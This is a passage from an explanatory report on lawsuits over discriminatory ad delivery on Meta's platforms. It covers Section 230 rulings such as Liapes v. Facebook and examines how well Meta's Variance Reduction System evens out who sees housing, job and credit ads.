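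Meta's formal answer was due on 14 August 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases, listed *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* as ongoing that November. No later ruling, appeal or settlement is public, so the case was probably still open in late 2026.

### The lawsuit over insurance ads

A California court had already considered whether ad delivery is Meta's own conduct. In 2020 Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman who wanted life insurance, sued Facebook on behalf of women and older people who had not received insurance ads. One life insurance ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 49. The advertisers had set those limits, but Liapes also alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

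Her evidence on delivery was weaker. It included a study by Carnegie Mellon researchers, who found that about 58% of the credit ads they reviewed went to a larger share of men than of women, despite neutral targeting. The researchers observed ads that other people had placed, so their method is less able to rule out other causes than a paired-ad audit.

The trial court dismissed the case, reasoning that Facebook's tools were neutral and that Section 230 protected the company. In September 2023 the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* Like the D.C. judge, it assumed that the allegations were true.

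California's Unruh Civil Rights Act guarantees equal service in all businesses, but except in disability cases it forbids only intentional discrimination, so disparate impact alone does not violate it. The court held that Liapes had alleged intent because she claimed that Facebook's tools sorted people by age and gender and so were not neutral. It did not matter that Facebook wanted to show relevant ads and make money. A business may treat customers differently based on conditions that anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon, but gender is not such a condition. The court added that a measured skew could still help to prove intent.

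On Section 230, the court held that Facebook had helped create the alleged illegality. It relied on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*. In that case, a federal appeals court denied protection to a website that required users to state their sex and family status and used the answers to decide which rooms they could see. Facebook similarly required users to give their age and gender and used this information to decide who saw an ad. The court also cited *Vargas v. Facebook*, a June 2023 federal appeals ruling on housing ads. The law firm Pillsbury (2023) criticized that ruling for making the limits of Section 230 less clear.

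Facebook asked the Supreme Court of California to review the decision. ICLE (2023), a law and economics think tank, supported the request and called the ruling a "boundless theory of liability". On 10 January 2024 the court refused to hear the case or to strip the ruling of its force as precedent, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Results from the petition conference 1/10/24* (2024). The ruling therefore binds trial courts across the state. Liapes's lawyers at Outten & Golden (2024) announced that her case could proceed on its merits, but no later outcome is public. Since January 2025 Meta's limits on financial ads have barred US insurers from targeting by age or gender, so the main dispute about new ads is now over delivery.

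### Is delivery Meta's own conduct?

Both courts treated ad delivery as Meta's own conduct. The California court relied on the allegation that Facebook used age and gender as data. The D.C. judge reasoned that the ads came from colleges, but Meta alone decided who would see them.

If Meta proved that its models used only clicks and other behavior, Liapes's claim about delivery would probably fail, since California's law doesn't cover disparate impact. Facebook's tools would also look more like the neutral ones that Section 230 protects. The Equal Rights Center could still pursue its disparate impact claim. The D.C. judge's reasoning on Section 230 might still hold too, although she described the alleged steering as based on actual or perceived race.

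Her reasoning also fits delivery better. A college ad is lawful whoever sees it, so it is hard to say that Meta helped write something illegal. Goldman (2023), a law professor, makes a similar objection to the *Liapes* ruling in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* He asks how choosing an audience could turn Facebook into a creator of the ad.

The best argument against both courts' rulings is that choosing who receives other people's material is part of publishing it. A newspaper that prints an ad only in its suburban edition is acting as a publisher, and Section 230 bars treating online services as the publisher of other people's content. A court that ordered Meta to deliver college ads more evenly would be telling it how to publish them. Goldman adds that the California ruling could threaten almost all ad targeting by age or gender, and that restricting the publication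 of ads raises free speech concerns.

Some appeals courts have applied Section 230 broadly to Meta. Four days after the D.C. order, in a case brought after a mass shooting in Buffalo, a New York court ruled that the law barred claims over user content that platforms' algorithms had made accessible. Hogan Lovells, whose lawyers had filed a brief supporting that result, describes the case in *A win for online speech in Patterson v. Meta* (2025). According to Mealey's (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of a suit in April 2026 over posts against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, because other people had written the posts.

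In both of those cases, though, the alleged harm came from the content of the posts. The content of the college ads harmed nobody, and there would be no complaint if Meta had shown them evenly. That is a good reason to treat delivery differently from content, but no appeals court is known to have ruled on a discrimination claim about delivery alone.

Courts have also limited Section 230 in cases about the design of Meta's platforms. Massachusetts's highest court held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims that Meta had designed Instagram to make children use it compulsively and had misled the public about its safety. Meta (2026) attached that ruling to a June filing with the US Supreme Court. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported Meta's opponents, a federal appeals court refused in August to hear Meta's early appeal in a similar case and left the Section 230 question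 undecided.

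## Whether the housing remedy works for job and credit ads

The complaints about job and college ads seek more even delivery. Meta already has a system meant to provide this, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it built for housing ads and voluntarily extended to US job and credit ads in 2023. There is good evidence that the VRS evens out the delivery of housing ads, but the little evidence on job and credit ads suggests that it has much less effect on them.

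### How the VRS changes who sees an ad

The VRS adjusts an ad's bid according to who has already seen the ad. Meta explains in its 2023 white paper that the ad first runs without adjustment while the system counts its impressions, the times it is shown. The system then compares each group's share of the impressions with the share expected from the eligible audience. If women have had too few, it raises the bid for users whose past activity suggests that showing them the ad would narrow the gap. It recounts and readjusts throughout the campaign.

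In the invented auction described earlier, a trucking ad scored 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12 for a user with a predicted 1% chance of clicking, and lost to a rival ad that scored 0.15. If the VRS multiplied the bid by 1.5, the trucking ad would score 10 × 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.17 and win. For a user with a predicted 2% chance, a multiplier of 0.5 would cut the score from 0.22 to 0.12, and the ad would lose.

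Meta's engineers made the real upward multiplier large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, according to *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). In a version that could also lower bids, the downward multiplier sent the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

The VRS works from a numerical summary of the content and ads a user has interacted with, and never receives the user's own gender, age or race. Meta says the summary is likely to correlate somewhat with those traits. The method depends on that correlation, because the system would have no way to find more women if their interactions looked exactly like men's.

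To count impressions by group, Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census data. It adds random noise to the race counts to protect individuals' privacy. One model handles gender and another race, and the system raises the bid only if both recommend it. If an ad has reached too few women but too many Black users, the system will therefore probably not raise the bid to show it to a Black woman.

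Meta defends this approach by arguing that cleaning up a model's input data can't fix every disparity, because people's preferences may reflect past injustice. The VRS instead corrects the outcome whatever the cause, including competition from other advertisers. This is an advantage over a lawsuit, in which the complainant may have to show that Meta's models used sex or race.

### The formula and the housing targets

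The settlement measures an ad's skew by its *variance*:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of impressions − expected share|

If men and women should each get 50% of the impressions but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to remove the gap.

If Facebook's job hunters are treated as the expected audience, the North Carolina truck-driver ad had a variance of about 0.49, nearly five times the 10% limit used for housing ads. Men made up 94% of the ad's viewers and women 5%, while the job hunters were 45.3% men and 54.6% women, so the variance is ½ × (|0.94 − 0.453| + |0.05 − 0.546|). This is only an illustration, because the real baseline counts impressions rather than people and the ad's exact eligible audience is unknown. If the expected audience were instead people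 interested in trucks, 41% of whom were women, the variance would still have been about 0.36.

The government required only a percentage of housing ads to meet the limit, and that percentage rose in stages. The two sides set these targets in a January 2023 letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives Meta's later results. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which made up the vast majority of housing ads.

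| Variance limit | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% of ads | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

These percentages don't show how much of the success was due to the VRS, since many housing ads would have met the limits anyway. Meta's engineers measured the system's effect in a two-week experiment on live ads. The version that could both raise and lower bids cut the number of ads over the 10% limit by 76% for gender and 54% for race. In 2024, with the VRS in place, 6% of housing ads exceeded the gender limit and 16% exceeded the race limit. If the VRS was as effective that year as in the experiment, roughly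 a quarter of housing ads would have exceeded the gender limit without it, and about a third would have exceeded the race limit.

### How far the reviewer could check

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. It recalculated the variance of each housing ad from totals that Meta had compiled, and its results exactly matched those Meta had reported. The match shows only that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly.

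The firm also tested the earlier steps with artificial data and found that Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience did not favor any group. The results were sensitive to how probable a racial group had to be before Meta assigned a user to it. Meta used a cutoff of 50%, which Guidehouse considered standard practice. The firm also noticed that some samples were too small and that Meta had left some impressions out of the counts. It calculated that these problems could not have changed the outcome, because Meta had exceeded its targets by more than the largest effect the problems could have had.

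Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information on costs. The settlement did allow Guidehouse to request more information and provided for a court to settle any dispute over it. Guidehouse's findings are good evidence that Meta met the targets by Meta's own measurements, but they can't rule out errors in the underlying records.

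### The outside test

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running two copies of each of their own ads, one labelled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and one without the label. Meta may reject a real housing ad that lacks the label, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records and were balanced by race and gender. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

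The VRS reduced the race variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. It made less difference in the 18 gender tests because the variance was already under 5% without it in 15 of them.

The researchers could not see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the VRS. This makes the VRS look better, because ads tend to lie close to their own average. Still, ads as different as those for golf and a hair product reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which would be unlikely if the VRS had no effect. Some of the improvement may instead come from Meta removing sensitive data from its models for housing, job and credit ads, which the label may also trigger.

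The VRS copies were delivered more evenly, but on average they reached 9.82% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Advertisers usually paid more per person in these tests, although Meta says in its white paper that such adjustments to bids do not necessarily change what advertisers pay, because the price also depends on rival ads and on quality.

In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, the VRS copy reached fewer people in both groups, an effect known as levelling down. If the same happened with a trucking ad, fewer men would learn of the job and no more women would.

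### The test on job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues then ran the hair-product ad with employment and credit labels. They predicted that it would reach mostly Black users without the VRS, and it did. They estimated the expected Black share at 42%. Because the test included only two racial groups, the variance is the difference between the actual Black share and that figure.

| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions | Approximate variance |
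|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| None, so no VRS | 60–65% | 18–23% |

The ad stayed above the 10% limit in every run with an employment or credit label. The researchers conclude that Meta applies looser standards to these ads than to housing ads. But the VRS may have barely operated on these ads, and the small improvement may have come from removing sensitive data from the models. The results are consistent with both explanations.

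This is the best public evidence on the voluntary extension, but it is limited. The researchers used one ad and three audiences, measured only race, and did not advertise a real job or loan. A campaign with a larger budget might do better because the system would have more impressions to learn from. The test also has little bearing on the truck drivers' complaint, which concerns sex and age. It does show that an employment or credit label doesn't guarantee the result that the housing label produced for the same ad.

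Meta could use records it already keeps to determine whether the remedy works for job and credit ads. According to its white paper, Meta measures variance a final time when each ad's campaign ends, and Guidehouse's reports show that Meta can summarize such figures without identifying users. Imana and colleagues urge Meta to publish its targets for job and credit ads.

The difference between the labels could matter a great deal to lenders, because the court's targets covered mortgage ads, while ads for credit cards and car loans had only the voluntary version.

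It is also unclear whether the VRS covers insurance and other financial ads. Imana and colleagues expected Meta to include them from January 2025, which conflicts with Brody's later account. Austin announced in October 2023 that Meta would start using the VRS for housing and job ads in Canada that month.

### What a low variance can hide

Even if Meta applied the housing targets to job ads, an ad could meet them without giving women a fair chance to see it, because the variance formula counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women receive the same number of impressions, so the variance would be zero if equal shares were expected, even though 99 more men than women saw the ad. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

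The expected shares have a similar weakness. The Justice Department agreed that Meta would weight each member of the eligible audience by the number of ads of any kind that person had seen in the past 30 days. In an audience of 50 men and 50 women where each man saw 20 ads a month and each woman saw 10, the expected female share would be a third, not half. The weighting makes the target easier for Meta to reach, because people can see ads only when they are online. But it gives less weight to groups that use Facebook less.

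The baseline also depends on whom the advertiser targets. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists of voters to target their housing-labelled ads, so the VRS evidently works with uploaded lists. If a trucking firm could upload a list that was 95% male, the VRS would aim for an audience about 95% male, because it can correct only the imbalance that Meta's delivery system adds.

Because the system measures gender and race separately, it can also fail to detect when an ad excludes people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. If half of an ad's viewers were Black men and half were white women, the ad could score perfectly on both measures without reaching any Black women.

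The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million. For race, 19% of ads could exceed the 10% limit, and those could be the largest ads. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 US political ads, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Exempting those ads would exclude about four times as many impressions as exempting 19% at random.

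This shows a gap in the rules but doesn't show that Meta exploited it. The reviewer's figures are weak evidence that it did not, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits slightly more often than the wider group that included smaller ads. But the figures don't show how the very largest campaigns performed. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for small and large campaigns.

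### Splitting the budget instead

Some of these problems come from Meta's design and might be avoidable. Imana and colleagues divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared them with a single $20 campaign using the VRS, again in 36 pairs. In most comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. It was also easier to understand, because an advertiser could see how much it was spending on each group.

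An employer can't use this method itself, because Meta bars job advertisers from targeting by gender. The researchers propose that Meta split the budget instead, using race estimates like those it uses for the VRS. Meta would then have to sort individual users by race and sex, which it designed the VRS to avoid, and it might expose itself to a disparate treatment claim. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach than others.

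In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) tried a version of the method on Google Ads with a US state agency. The agency was advertising a website for people starting businesses and wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google had been showing the ads to more men than women. The researchers split the budget by gender and included users whose gender Google did not know. Leaving those users out would have excluded people with little online history, who are more likely to be poor, and many non-binary people.

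The split reduced the skew and cost less than targeting men and women alone, but some trade-off between cost and balance remained. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Imana and colleagues compared budget splitting with the VRS, not with ordinary delivery. The trial shows that the method can work in a real campaign. But it involved only one advertiser, and people searching on Google have already shown an interest in the subject, unlike people scrolling through Facebook.

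Ebadolahi, writing for the advocacy group Upturn, draws on the 2025 evaluation to propose minimum standards for any such system. The system should cover ads for education, insurance and health care as well as housing, jobs and credit, and should balance the number of people reached without simply showing the ad to fewer people. She also wants advertisers to know what compliance costs them and outside auditors to have enough data to check the results.

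Her proposal to follow users' stated preferences is harder to combine with the rest. If more men than women asked to see trucking jobs, following those preferences would produce a mostly male audience. But it would help women who are looking for trucking jobs and aren't shown the ads now because of Meta's predictions. Neither the VRS nor an equal split of the budget is designed to reach those women.

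### Age and the end of court oversight

The VRS probably does not correct for age, although a large part of the truck drivers' charge concerns older workers. Meta's white paper lists age among the traits the system was designed to balance. But Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) says the first launch would focus on gender and estimated race, and the engineers' paper reports results only for those two. The housing targets don't include age either.

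Later accounts conflict on whether the VRS adjusts for age. Corpus and Koenecke write that it does, but they also date its launch to 2024, a year too late. Ebadolahi wrote in 2025 that it protected against discrimination only by race and gender. Her account fits Meta's technical papers better, and Meta is not known to have announced adding age. If Meta has not added it, the VRS would not directly correct the delivery of a job ad that reached almost nobody over 55.

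Meta's duty to run the VRS on housing ads ended on 27 June 2026, when court oversight ended. It is not publicly known whether Meta has since kept the system, weakened it or switched it off. The legal position for job and credit ads did not change, because Meta had always been free to stop using the system on them.

The United States' promise not to sue Meta again under the Fair Housing Act over the same allegations also expired with the agreement. The government permanently gave up its claims over conduct before the settlement, but it can now sue over how Meta has delivered housing ads since then.
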